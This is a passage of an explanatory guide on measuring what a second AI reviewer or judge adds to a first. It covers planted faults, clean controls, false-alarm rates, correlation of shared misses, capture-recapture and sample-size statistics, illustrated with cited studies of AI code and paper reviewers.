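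Models still differ in how strictly they score. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had three models score the same review comments from nine AI reviewers. The three models generally agreed on which of two reviewing methods was better but not on how many bugs the reviewers had found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the lowest detection rate for eight of the nine reviewers. It matched the majority opinion of three developers on 71.7% of 60 reviews, although the developers often disagreed with one another too.

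A judge that favours one checker can decide the outcome of a comparison, whereas equal strictness towards all checkers does limited harm. Both of Mahmud's judges rated explanations from their own model family more favourably, by up to nine percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The safest choice is to use a judge from neither checker's family and have a person check its decisions.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) shows how to do the human check. Two security researchers read 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other every time and with the judge on 48 of the 50; in the other two, the judge had rejected a genuine match. The team also read every finding the judge had accepted and found only one mistake. Checking only the accepted findings would have missed the wrongly rejected matches, which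 were the more common error.

However, those 50 findings came from five methods, or about ten each, which is too few to show whether the judge treated the methods equally. The 60 reviews that Pereira's developers labelled can't show this either, because they all came from one AI reviewer. With two checkers, the experimenter should draw a separate sample of reports from each, include some that the matcher rejected, and remove the checkers' names before anyone reads the reports. The samples will show whether the matcher misses many more of one checker's catches than the other's. When only one checker appears to have caught a fault, it also helps to read the other checker's whole review of that artifact. In Song's main comparison, this would mean checking 50 faults.

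### A checker that rejects everything

Suppose the second checker rejects every artifact without reading it. If a rejection counts as a catch, it catches everything the first checker missed, so its added catch rate and the union recall are both 100% and there are no joint escapes. But it would also reject a perfect artifact, so its verdicts don't help distinguish faulty artifacts from sound ones. A checker could get a similar result under Song's scoring by objecting to every line of a program, because each planted error with a line number would earn its 3 points.

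In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write programs that judge solutions to a task. In the records they analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every solution they were given for that task.

With clean controls, the experimenter can expose them by comparing two rates:

- sensitivity = faulty artifacts rejected ÷ all faulty artifacts
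- false-alarm rate = clean artifacts rejected ÷ all clean artifacts
- difference = sensitivity − false-alarm rate

Statisticians call the difference informedness, or Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that rejects everything, accepts everything or tosses a coin. (If the checkers return lists of problems instead of verdicts, the experimenter can count false alarms per clean artifact.)

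Mahmud's reviewers differed far more in their false alarms than in their catches. Here are four of the twelve, with the imaginary checker for comparison:

| Reviewer | Buggy modules rejected | Correct modules rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 110 | 2 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 114 | 15 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 112 | 67 | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 47 | 32% |
| Rejects everything | 114 | 114 | 0% |

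GPT-4.1 caught more faults than Claude Haiku 5.5, but it also rejected 59% of the correct modules, the highest rate of the twelve reviewers, while Haiku rejected 2%, the lowest. When reviewers rejected correct modules, some had misapplied the rules of the language, some had invented requirements about timing or resets, and others had objected to legal constructions they considered improper. GPT-4.1 did much better when Mahmud asked it to trace the module's behaviour and give its reasons before the verdict. Its sensitivity fell from 98% to 91%, but its false-alarm rate fell from 59% to 19%, so the gap between the two rose from 39 to 72 percentage points. An experimenter who counted only catches would have concluded that the new prompt made GPT-4.1 worse.

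The fairest version of the calculation for a second checker uses only the artifacts that the first checker accepted. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked first and Gemini 3.8 Flash second, Haiku accepted four buggy modules and 112 correct ones. Gemini rejected all four buggy modules and 14 of the correct ones, so its added catch rate is 100% and its added false-alarm rate is 12.5%. The difference is 87.5 percentage points, whereas a second checker that rejected everything would score zero.

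The difference between the two rates treats them as equally important, but the people paying for the review may not. In this example, the second checker adds 3.5 false alarms for every extra bug it catches, which is worth it if a missed bug would ruin a chip. This ratio would be higher in ordinary use if fewer modules had bugs.

### More rejections without better judgement

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) show in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* that extra catches can easily mislead. They took correct plans for tasks such as changing a customer's order and made faulty copies by replacing one action. Six AI models then reviewed the faulty and correct plans separately, with one to eight actions shown at once. The error was always in the last action, so only the amount the model had to review at once varied.

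Llama 3.3 70B rejected more shop plans, both faulty and correct, when it saw more of each plan. With one action on view, it rejected 76.5% of faulty plans and 41.9% of correct ones, a difference of 34.6 percentage points. With eight, it rejected 97.0% and 93.5%, a difference of only 3.5 points. The difference was largest with two actions, at about 60 points. All six models did best with one or two actions on view.

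There were only 31 correct shop plans, so the false-alarm rates are rough. In a second set of tasks, with 200 correct plans, the rates moved in the same direction, with Llama's sensitivity rising from 82.1% to 100% and its false-alarm rate from 32.0% to 81.5%.

Many of the false alarms were understandable, because when the model was shown several actions, it wasn't given the results of the earlier ones and often couldn't confirm that the last one was right. When Han and colleagues supplied those results for the shop plans, Llama's false-alarm rate with eight actions fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. Its sensitivity also fell, to between 74% and 80% across the different lengths, which suggests that most of the extra catches had come from a general tendency to flag actions as wrong. A second checker with a stricter prompt or less information than the first could easily produce extra catches in the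 same way.

### Real errors that nobody planted

Song's scoring counts a correct report of a natural fault as a false alarm, even though in ordinary use the second checker would be there to find natural faults.

Pereira and colleagues credit such reports separately. They count a comment that identifies the known bug as a hit and any other constructive comment as a "valid suggestion". The two measures can differ widely. 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The category of valid suggestions is too broad for measuring what a second checker adds, though, because it groups another serious bug with advice on style.

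It is better to give confirmed natural faults their own category. To confirm one, somebody who doesn't know which checker reported it tries to reproduce the failure or find the sentence in the requirement that the artifact violates. A confirmed natural fault counts as neither a catch of a planted fault nor a false alarm, and it should stay out of the added catch rate because nobody knows how many other natural faults both checkers missed. The experimenter can still publish the natural faults that each checker found, which may be good evidence that the second checker is useful.

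If a clean control turns out to contain a natural fault, the experimenter should correct the data by repairing or removing that control for every checker, including any that accepted it. Mahmud's 325 recorded false rejections still include 12 rejections of the module that contradicted its specification. Claude Haiku 5.5 made one of those 12, out of its total of two recorded false rejections. Without that module, its false-alarm rate would be 1 in 113.

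The faulty copy of the artifact will usually contain the same natural fault. A checker may reject the copy because of that fault and overlook the planted one. If any rejection counts as a catch, the checker gets credit for finding a planted fault it missed.

### Correct work that looks wrong

Clean controls can also be too ordinary. If every clean control is the standard answer to an exercise, and every faulty artifact is an altered copy of that answer, a checker that has memorized the standard answers will get a perfect score by rejecting everything else. It would be useless on real work, where most tasks have many correct solutions.

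Some controls should therefore be correct but unusual. Here is one for the shop's function:

```python
def average_order(orders, today):
    totals = [o.total for o in orders
              if 0 <= (today - o.date).days <= 30 and not o.refunded]
    return sum(totals) / max(len(totals), 1) / 100
```

The function doesn't test for an empty list, but it divides by at least 1, so it correctly returns zero when there are no orders. A checker that works through the code will accept it, but one that only looks for the test might reject it because removing that test was a fault in the original.

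Yin and colleagues included 1,344 such variants among their 1,566 correct solutions, 840 with only cosmetic changes and 504 that solved the task in a different way. The judging programs written by the 19 models rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct ones. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program whose list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed, and the program rejected all nine correct solutions. The models wrote these programs in advance, so a model that reads each solution itself may be more flexible.

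Whoever confirms that an unusual control is correct must judge it by the requirement, not by its resemblance to the standard answer. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some of the written criteria an AI judge used to assess software repairs followed the reference repair too closely. After people made those criteria more general, the judge could accept a wider range of correct repairs.

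The experiment also needs enough controls to measure a low false-alarm rate. With 31 controls, as in the shop plans, a checker that wrongly rejects 9% of clean work still has about a one in twenty chance of accepting them all.

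## Counting unique catches and shared misses

Once the matcher has decided every catch, the results for two checkers fit into a table of four counts. Suppose that 40 artifacts carry five seeded faults each, 200 in all, and that two checkers produce these results:

| | Second caught | Second missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First caught | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| First missed | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

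The first checker has 80 escapes and the second has 90, and 50 faults are joint escapes. Researchers sum up such a table with several measures, which answer different questions:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added catch rate | 30 ÷ 80 | 37.5% | How many of the first checker's misses does the second catch? |
| Union recall | 150 ÷ 200 | 75% | How many of all the faults does at least one checker catch? |
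| Jaccard overlap | 80 ÷ 150 | 53% | How similar are the two lists of catches? |
| Joint escapes expected by chance | 80 × 90 ÷ 200 | 36 (actual: 50) | Do the checkers miss the same faults more often than chance would produce? |
| Phi correlation | formula below | 0.29 | How strong is that tendency? |

### What the second checker adds

The added catch rate comes closest to what a buyer wants to know. The second checker's recall over all 200 faults is higher, at 55%, because it did much better on the faults the first checker had already caught (80 of 120, or 67%). A buyer who knows only the recall will therefore expect too much of the checker as a second reviewer.

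The rate applies only to one pair of checkers in one order. With the order reversed, it is 40 out of 90, or 44%. A better first checker would leave fewer and probably harder faults, so a rate measured behind one model may not hold behind another. The percentage also doesn't show the number of escapes, so a checker that catches one escape out of two scores higher than one that catches 30 out of 80. The rate means little without the false alarms, since the imaginary checker that rejects everything would catch every escape.

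Union recall is 75%, so one fault in four gets past both checkers. It is a poor measure of what the second checker adds, because it would be 60% even if the second checker found nothing new. The second checker adds 15 percentage points to the 60% that the first reached alone.

### Why low overlap can mislead

Between them, the two checkers caught 150 of the faults. Both caught 80 of those, so the Jaccard overlap is 80/150, or 53%. The overlap doesn't count faults that both checkers missed, so it would be the same however many there were.

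A low overlap can mean that one of the checkers finds very little, though people often read it as a sign that the two complement each other. Suppose a weak checker replaces the second one and catches only 20 faults, all of which the first checker also caught. The overlap falls to 20 out of 120, or 17%, although the new checker adds nothing. Song, whose two checkers had an overlap of 41%, warns that differences in detection rates or in the number of reported problems can lower the overlap.

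### Shared misses compared with chance

Some joint escapes would occur even if the checkers missed faults independently. The first checker missed 40% of the faults and the second missed 45%, so by chance both would miss 40% × 45% = 18%, or 36 of the 200. In fact, 50 faults escaped both. The extra 14 are correlated escapes, and without them union recall would have been 82% instead of 75%.

The phi correlation puts this tendency on a scale that does not depend on the number of faults:

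φ = (80 × 50 − 40 × 30) ÷ √(120 × 80 × 110 × 90) ≈ 0.29

The numerator multiplies the two cells in which the checkers agree and subtracts the product of the two cells in which they differ. The denominator uses the totals for each checker's catches and misses. Phi is 0 if the checkers miss faults independently and 1 if they catch exactly the same ones. It is negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

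Several checkers can share many misses even when the phi between their errors is modest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Each model disagreed with the majority of 100 people on roughly 28–36% of 1,000 items, and the average phi between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

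Kohli also converts phi into an effective number of judges, *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) for *k* judges, which is about 2.2 for the nine judges. For two checkers with a phi of 0.29, it is 1.55. This number can't replace the added catch rate, because it describes how much information a majority vote contains, and two checkers that report everything they find are not voting.

A low phi doesn't prove that the second checker is useful, because phi cannot reach 1 when two checkers catch very different numbers of faults. The checker that catches 20 faults, none of them unique, has a phi of 0.27, almost the same as the checker with 30 unique catches.

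Published correlations are also hard to compare unless the paper names its measure. *An Evolutionary Approach for Creating of Diverse Classifier Ensembles* (2022) lists five measures for pairs of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), including a correlation coefficient and the Q-statistic. For the invented table, Q is (4,000 − 1,200) ÷ (4,000 + 1,200) = 0.54, nearly twice phi. The double-fault measure, also on the list, is the share of cases that both get wrong, here 25%. *Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification* (2019) says it is used because simultaneous errors matter more than simultaneous successes.

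### Faults of different kinds in one table

Combining easy and hard faults in one table can make two checkers look more alike than they are. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) provides counts that show this. Farrag planted nine faults in each of 47 software design documents, 423 in all. In each document, three faults each removed a decision that the developer and an AI model had agreed on in a scripted conversation, three contradicted a requirement that appeared only in that conversation, and three were errors that a reader could find in the document itself.

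Farrag compared the catches of a five-stage review tool from Google with the combined catches of three single reviews. Both methods used Anthropic's Claude Opus and saw the document without the conversation. The last column below shows the result of the chance calculation for each row of Farrag's counts.

| Type of fault | Both | Single reviews only | Five-stage tool only | Neither | Neither, by chance |
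|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed decision | 67 | 31 | 9 | 34 | 20 |
| Conflict with the conversation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 138 | 138 |
| Error visible in the document | 112 | 19 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| All faults | 179 | 51 | 11 | 182 | 106 |

Pooling all the faults gives 76 correlated escapes and a phi of 0.72, which overstates how similar the two methods' weaknesses are. Of the 182 joint escapes, 138 are conflicts that a reviewer could hardly find without the conversation, because Farrag deliberately rejected any that test reviewers found from the document alone. When the joint escapes expected by chance are calculated for each fault type and added up, they come to 160, which leaves only 22 above chance. Phi is 0.44 for removed decisions, 0.54 for visible errors and about zero for the conflicts.

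An experimenter should therefore calculate the expected joint escapes within each type of fault and add them up. Faults of one type may still differ in difficulty. To account for this, Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's errors within the groups. Shuffling reduced the average phi from 0.39 to 0.06. Difficulty therefore explained little of the correlation in that test, at least to the extent that human disagreement shows what AI models find difficult.

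### Which checker is better

McNemar's test is a common way to compare two checkers on the same faults. It ignores the faults that both caught or both missed and compares the unique catches, 40 for the first checker and 30 for the second. If the checkers were equally good, each of these 70 faults would be equally likely to fall in either group. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would then happen about 28% of the time, so the result isn't good evidence that the first checker is better.

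McNemar's test measures whether the checkers catch different numbers of faults, but the value of a second checker depends on how many new faults it catches. If each checker had 40 unique catches, the test would find no difference, even though the second checker had added 40 faults that the first missed. If the first had 40 unique catches and the second had none, the test would show a clear difference, but the second checker would have added nothing.

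A confidence interval around the difference in recall also compares the checkers' overall skill, even when it uses paired results. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual formula for two models that answered the same questions, which uses the difference on each question. In the example, the first checker's recall is five percentage points higher, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Pairing makes this comparison more precise, since treating the two results as if they came from separate sets of faults would give a standard error of 4.9 points.

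The experimenter needs to know how much the second checker adds and whether that exceeds the second-run baseline. Testing whether the added catch rate is above zero isn't very useful, because one confirmed unique catch already proves that the second checker can add something.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Capture-recapture is the two-list method from the 1977 Air Force report. For the invented example it gives an estimated total of

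120 × 110 ÷ 80 = 165.

The formula assumes that the second checker catches two thirds of all faults, because it caught two thirds of the 120 that the first checker caught. But it caught only 37.5% of the faults that the first checker missed, so its actual recall is 55%. As a result, the formula estimates that both checkers missed 15 faults, when they actually missed 50.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the three counts the method needs for two inspectors: the defects that only the first found, those that only the second found, and those that both found. The method uses these counts to estimate three unknowns, the total number of defects and each inspector's detection rate. Three counts are not enough to also estimate how far the inspectors miss the same defects, so the method has to assume that they miss them independently.

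Farrag's counts show how far too low this estimate can be. The combined single reviews caught 230 faults, the five-stage tool caught 190 and both caught 179, which gives an estimated total of 244. The two methods had found 241 faults between them, so the estimate implies that about three were left, when there were actually 182. Most of these were the conflicts that neither method could detect, but the estimate is also poor for removed decisions, where it implies four undiscovered faults and there were 34.

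More complex versions drop some of the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether they allow bugs to differ in how easy they are to find and testers to differ in skill. These versions need more reviewers, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for good estimates from inspections at four reviewers.

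Assuming independence can also make extra reviews look more effective than they are. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, applies capture-recapture to its own records of AI-assisted review and says the method predicts that two or three structured passes will find nearly all defects. Three passes that each find 60% of the defects would together find about 94% if they were independent, but fewer if they tend to miss the same ones.

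### What a pool of confirmed findings leaves out

Instead of planting faults, many studies of AI reviewers collect everything that several models reported, have people confirm which findings are real, and treat the confirmed ones as the full list of defects. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) did this with two months of reviews from one software team. Two to four models reviewed each of 18 artifacts, mostly code, and the confirmed list had 154 defects. Exactly one model had found 87 of them (56.5%), two had found 43, three had found 10 and four had found 14.

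Like other lists of known bugs, this one leaves out whatever every model missed, as Stone acknowledges. The gap distorts most comparisons between two checkers, as the invented example shows when the 50 joint escapes disappear:

| Measure | All 200 planted faults | Pool of 150 found faults |
|---|---|---|
| First checker's recall | 60% | 80% |
| Second checker's recall | 55% | 73% |
| Added catch rate | 37.5% | 100% |
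| Union recall | 75% | 100% |
| Jaccard overlap | 53% | 53% |
| Phi correlation | 0.29 | −0.30 |

The pool contains no joint escapes (faults that both checkers missed), so the second checker catches everything in it that the first missed. This would be true of any two checkers, however similar, as long as the second had at least one unique catch. Phi changes sign, so checkers with shared weaknesses seem to compensate for each other's weaknesses. Only the Jaccard overlap stays the same, because its formula doesn't include joint escapes.

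In the invented pool, exactly one checker found 70 of the 150 faults, or 47%, even though the two checkers' misses are positively correlated. Stone's 56.5% is therefore not evidence that different models miss defects independently. Stone presents the results as what one would expect if the models' errors were uncorrelated, and describes the misses as largely separate. The method guarantees that separation for an artifact with two reviewers, because if one reviewer missed a listed defect, the other must have found it.

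Stone also reports that one provider's models covered 33.6% of the 154 defects on average and that two providers' models covered 57.1%. But this calculation counts a defect as missed even if the provider's models never reviewed the artifact containing it. Alibaba's Qwen model caught 45 of the 88 defects it had a chance to find, or 51%, but the average counts this as 45 out of 154, or 29%. Some of the gain from a second provider therefore comes from reviewing more artifacts, and the data can't show how much comes from having two models review the same one.

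A pool's great advantage is that its defects are natural faults. If the confirmations are right, each of the 87 defects found by only one model is a real problem that another reviewer of the same artifact missed. A Claude model, from the same family as the reviewers, drafted the lists of confirmed defects, and a maintainer of the code then reviewed them. The pool also gives an upper limit on each model's recall for the artifacts it reviewed, because adding undiscovered defects could only lower that recall.

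### How much 200 faults can show

If the 80 escapes were independent, an added catch rate of 30 out of 80 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 48%. That is already wide, and faults in the same artifact usually aren't independent. A checker that misunderstands a program's purpose may miss all five faults in it, and a checker whose session crashes will miss them all too.

Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect. If each artifact contains *m* faults and the correlation between the results for two of them is ρ, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With five faults and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 200 faults give about as much information as 200 ÷ 1.8 = 111 independent ones. How much this widens the interval for the added catch rate depends on how the escapes are spread across artifacts. In the worst case, all 80 come from 16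 artifacts in which the first checker missed everything, and the interval runs from about 25% to 52%.

Even so, the 40 artifacts provide as much information as 111 artifacts with one fault each, and each checker does 40 reviews instead of 111. But spreading the same 200 faults over more artifacts would give a more precise answer.

The correlation between detections in the same paper varies between checkers, so an experimenter should estimate it from the data. In the astrophysics half of *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, which had 177 planted errors in 15 papers, Claude Opus 4.7 with a detailed prompt detected 53.3% of the errors it was scored on. Allowing for errors that shared a paper, the interval was 9.1 percentage points either way, compared with about 7.5 if the errors had been independent. For Skepthical, the researchers' own system, the interval was 6.2 points either way, slightly less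 than the 6.7 expected if the errors had been independent, possibly because nearly every paper had the same mix of error types and severities, which makes the papers more alike.

Such an interval is usually calculated by resampling the artifacts. A program draws 40 artifacts at random from the original 40, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Every artifact keeps all five of its faults and both checkers' results. The program calculates the added catch rate for the new sample, repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing individual faults instead would break up the groups and usually make the interval too narrow. Artifacts from the same source may also resemble each other, so Farrag, whose 47 documents came from 31 code repositories, also resampled whole repositories.

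### Repeated runs are not new faults

Running each checker three times on the 200 faults produces 600 results per checker, but from only 200 faults. Farrag ran the single reviewer three times on the same 141 removed decisions. It found 79 every time, 43 never, and the other 19 in some runs but not others. Treating the three runs as separate evidence would make the findings look far more certain than the data support. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, gives the same warning about repeated samples.

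*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, which also planted errors in manuscripts, grouped repeated results by error, giving 145 groups. This stops repeats from counting as new errors, but errors that share an artifact also need grouping by artifact. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used 36 programming tasks with 13 repeats of each. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and outcome. At 12.4, the 13 repeats of a task gave hardly more information than one. The paper concludes that adding tasks, rather than repeats, would have increased the tests' statistical power.

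Repeated runs still help show how much a table depends on luck. Song's first checker matched 56 planted errors in its first run, 37 in its second and 29 in its third, so tables built from different runs could look quite different. With three runs of each checker, the experimenter can make a four-cell table for each of the nine possible pairings and average the results. Comparing all of one checker's runs combined with a single run of the other would be unfair. In Farrag's data, the five-stage tool had 14 to 18 unique catches against any single review, but 11 against the three reviews combined.

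### Zero catches and the number of faults to plant

If the second checker had caught none of the 80 escapes, its true added catch rate could still be close to 4%, because a checker that catches 3.7% of such faults has about a one in twenty chance of catching none in 80 (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). If grouping made the 80 escapes equivalent to only 44 independent ones, the rate could be as high as 6.5%. Catching one in 25 missed faults matters little if they are typing errors but may matter a lot if they are security holes.

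Comparing two candidates for second checker takes even more data. Suppose a different model and a second run of the first model both review the 80 escapes and give different results on 24 of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) has a formula for the smallest difference that such a paired comparison is likely to detect. With the usual settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), that is about 17 percentage points, before any allowance for faults that share an artifact. If the different model caught ten percentage points more of the escapes than the second run, the experiment would probably not detect the difference.

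The number of faults to plant therefore depends on what share of them the first checker will miss. To measure an added catch rate of about 37.5% to within five percentage points either way, the experimenter needs roughly 360 escapes, even if they are independent. That means planting 900 faults if the first checker misses 40% of them, or 3,600 if it misses only 10%.

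## Why two checkers miss the same faults

A second checker from another company can miss the same faults as the first for three reasons. Models from rival companies can be closely related, the best models share many of their errors whoever made them, and even two checkers with nothing in common will miss the same faults if those faults are hard to detect. These reasons weaken each step of the usual argument for buying from another company, which is that different developers train their models differently, differently trained models have different weaknesses, and so one model will catch what the other misses.

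### Different companies, similar models

Perplexity's Decider is a checker that returns probabilities instead of written comments. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that it is a retrained version of Qwen3.8-27B, so a buyer who paired it with Qwen would be paying two companies for one underlying model.

Two models can be connected without anyone outside their companies knowing. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

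That pair is extreme, but models commonly agreed on wrong answers. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Kim and colleagues then looked at which pairs agreed most. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points among the 71 models and by 6.6 points among the 349. Among the 71, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, six times the effect of a shared developer. Among the 349, the same difference in accuracy raised agreement by only 5 points. Two leading models from rival companies may therefore have more errors in common than two mediocre models from the same company.

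These percentages can't be converted into the rate at which both checkers miss a planted error. They cover only the questions that both models got wrong, and a checker can miss a planted error in only one way, by not reporting it. Some of the agreement may also come from the test itself. Some wrong answers are tempting to people as well as models. And if the official answer is wrong, two good models will both choose the right one and be marked as sharing an error, which happens most often to the best models.

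*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Its measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so only agreement beyond that suggests a connection. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model was.

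They used it to study AI judges, which marked other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A checker's resemblance to the artifact's author therefore matters, as well as its resemblance to the other checker. If both checkers resemble the author, both may accept the author's mistakes.

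### Panels of judges

Studies of judge panels are closer to a checker's work, because each model has to decide whether something is right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Their main panel used five small open models with two prompts each, making ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones by the formula Kohli used for nine judges.

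They also tested leading models. These are the results on 400 pairs of answers that all the judges saw:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 |

Errors were more strongly correlated among the three models from different companies than among the three from Google. Across all the leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models, so using models from different companies did not make their errors more independent.

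The errors of leading and small models were much less correlated, at 0.07 on average, mainly because the small models made so many errors of their own. The error rates suggest that a small model is not the better second opinion, despite this low correlation. When GPT, Claude or Grok is wrong, another of the three is right roughly 40% of the time, and a small open model roughly 55% of the time. But the small model is also wrong on about a third of the pairs that the leading model got right, compared with 3% or 4% for another leading model.

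The high correlation among the best judges needs some caution, because wrong labels affect them most. If the reference choice were wrong for 12 of the 400 pairs, all three leading judges would probably be marked wrong on those 12, and the correlation would be about 0.36 even if their other errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random made little difference, but they tested this on the small models, which make so many errors that a few bad labels hardly matter. Mahmud's table of planted faults had the same problem, because it included correct modules that both reviewers rightly accepted.

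The nine models on Kohli's panel shared at least one bias that independent errors wouldn't explain, a tendency to answer "contradiction" wrongly. On the sentence pairs that all nine misjudged, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items.

Even a different kind of model may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the Decider and a similar model called Jev with three inexpensive language models on about 5,000 human-labelled judgements. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated passing the uncertain judgements to a language model. Even with ideal cut-offs, this improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage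 points.

Some of those shared errors may be differences in convention. In most of the tests, the judges had to give a grade, such as a level for an essay, and nearly all of them graded more harshly than the human raters, who had followed instructions that the models never saw.

### Difficulty alone produces shared misses

Two checkers can miss the same faults even if they share no training. Software engineers worked this out in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a vote among the versions. The method looked extremely safe if the versions failed independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained why they probably wouldn't, even if the teams never spoke to each other. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly,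 and every team is more likely to go wrong on those.

The same reasoning works for faults. Let θ be the probability that a checker misses a particular fault in one run. If two runs share no information, both miss that fault with probability θ × θ. Over all the faults,

share missed by both = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. Otherwise it adds joint escapes.

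Suppose that a checker misses each easy fault with probability 0.1 and each hard fault with probability 0.7, and that half the faults are easy and half are hard. It misses 40% on average, so independence would predict that two runs both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the faults. But both runs miss 0.01 of the easy faults and 0.49 of the hard ones, which averages to 0.25. The additional 0.09 is the variance of the miss probability across faults. A miss on the first run makes it more likely that the fault is a hard one, but doesn't influence the second run.

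Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to two methods that find different things difficult. With one set of difficulties for checker A and another for checker B,

share missed by both = mean of θ for A × mean of θ for B + covariance of the two.

The covariance is positive if the same faults tend to be hard for both checkers, and negative if faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose B has the opposite difficulties to A, missing A's easy faults with probability 0.7 and A's hard ones with probability 0.1. Then 7% of the faults are missed by both checkers, less than half of what independence predicts. B catches 82.5% of A's misses, whereas a checker with the same difficulties as A would catch 37.5%. Both candidates have a recall of 60%, so a buyer could not choose between them on recall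 alone.

The second model has to catch faults that the first tends to miss, and having different weaknesses doesn't guarantee that. It is more likely to catch them if the two work in different ways, for instance if one runs the code and the other compares it with the documentation.

*Modeling the Effects of Combining Diverse Software Fault Detection Techniques* (Littlewood, Popov, Strigini and Shryane, 2000) applied the model to finding faults and illustrated it with data from a railway signalling application. Repeating one technique is always less effective than independence predicts, unless all faults are equally hard to find, but combining two different techniques can be more effective than independence predicts.

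The mathematics also guarantees that, on average, a mixed pair of checkers misses no more faults than the average of the two unmixed pairs, A with A and B with B. But one of the unmixed pairs can still miss fewer than the mixed pair. If B misses the easy faults with probability 0.5 and the hard ones with probability 0.9, A and B together miss 34% of faults, two runs of A miss 25%, and two runs of B miss 53%. The mixed pair misses fewer than the unmixed pairs' average of 39%, but adding a second run of A would still catch more faults than adding B.

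### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran every program on a million test inputs.

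Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also shared failures.

The result started a long dispute. Critics, including Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, objected to how the students had developed and tested the programs, and argued that a more disciplined process would have produced better results. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 that they had tested one assumption, independence, and had never claimed that extra versions were useless. Likewise, a second checker may still catch a good share of the faults the first one misses, even if their misses are correlated.

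Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later traced the failures to the faults behind them and found that most of the shared failures came from flaws in how the students had tried to solve the problem. They concluded that small changes to the students' working conditions, such as having them use different programming languages, would probably not have prevented many of these failures.

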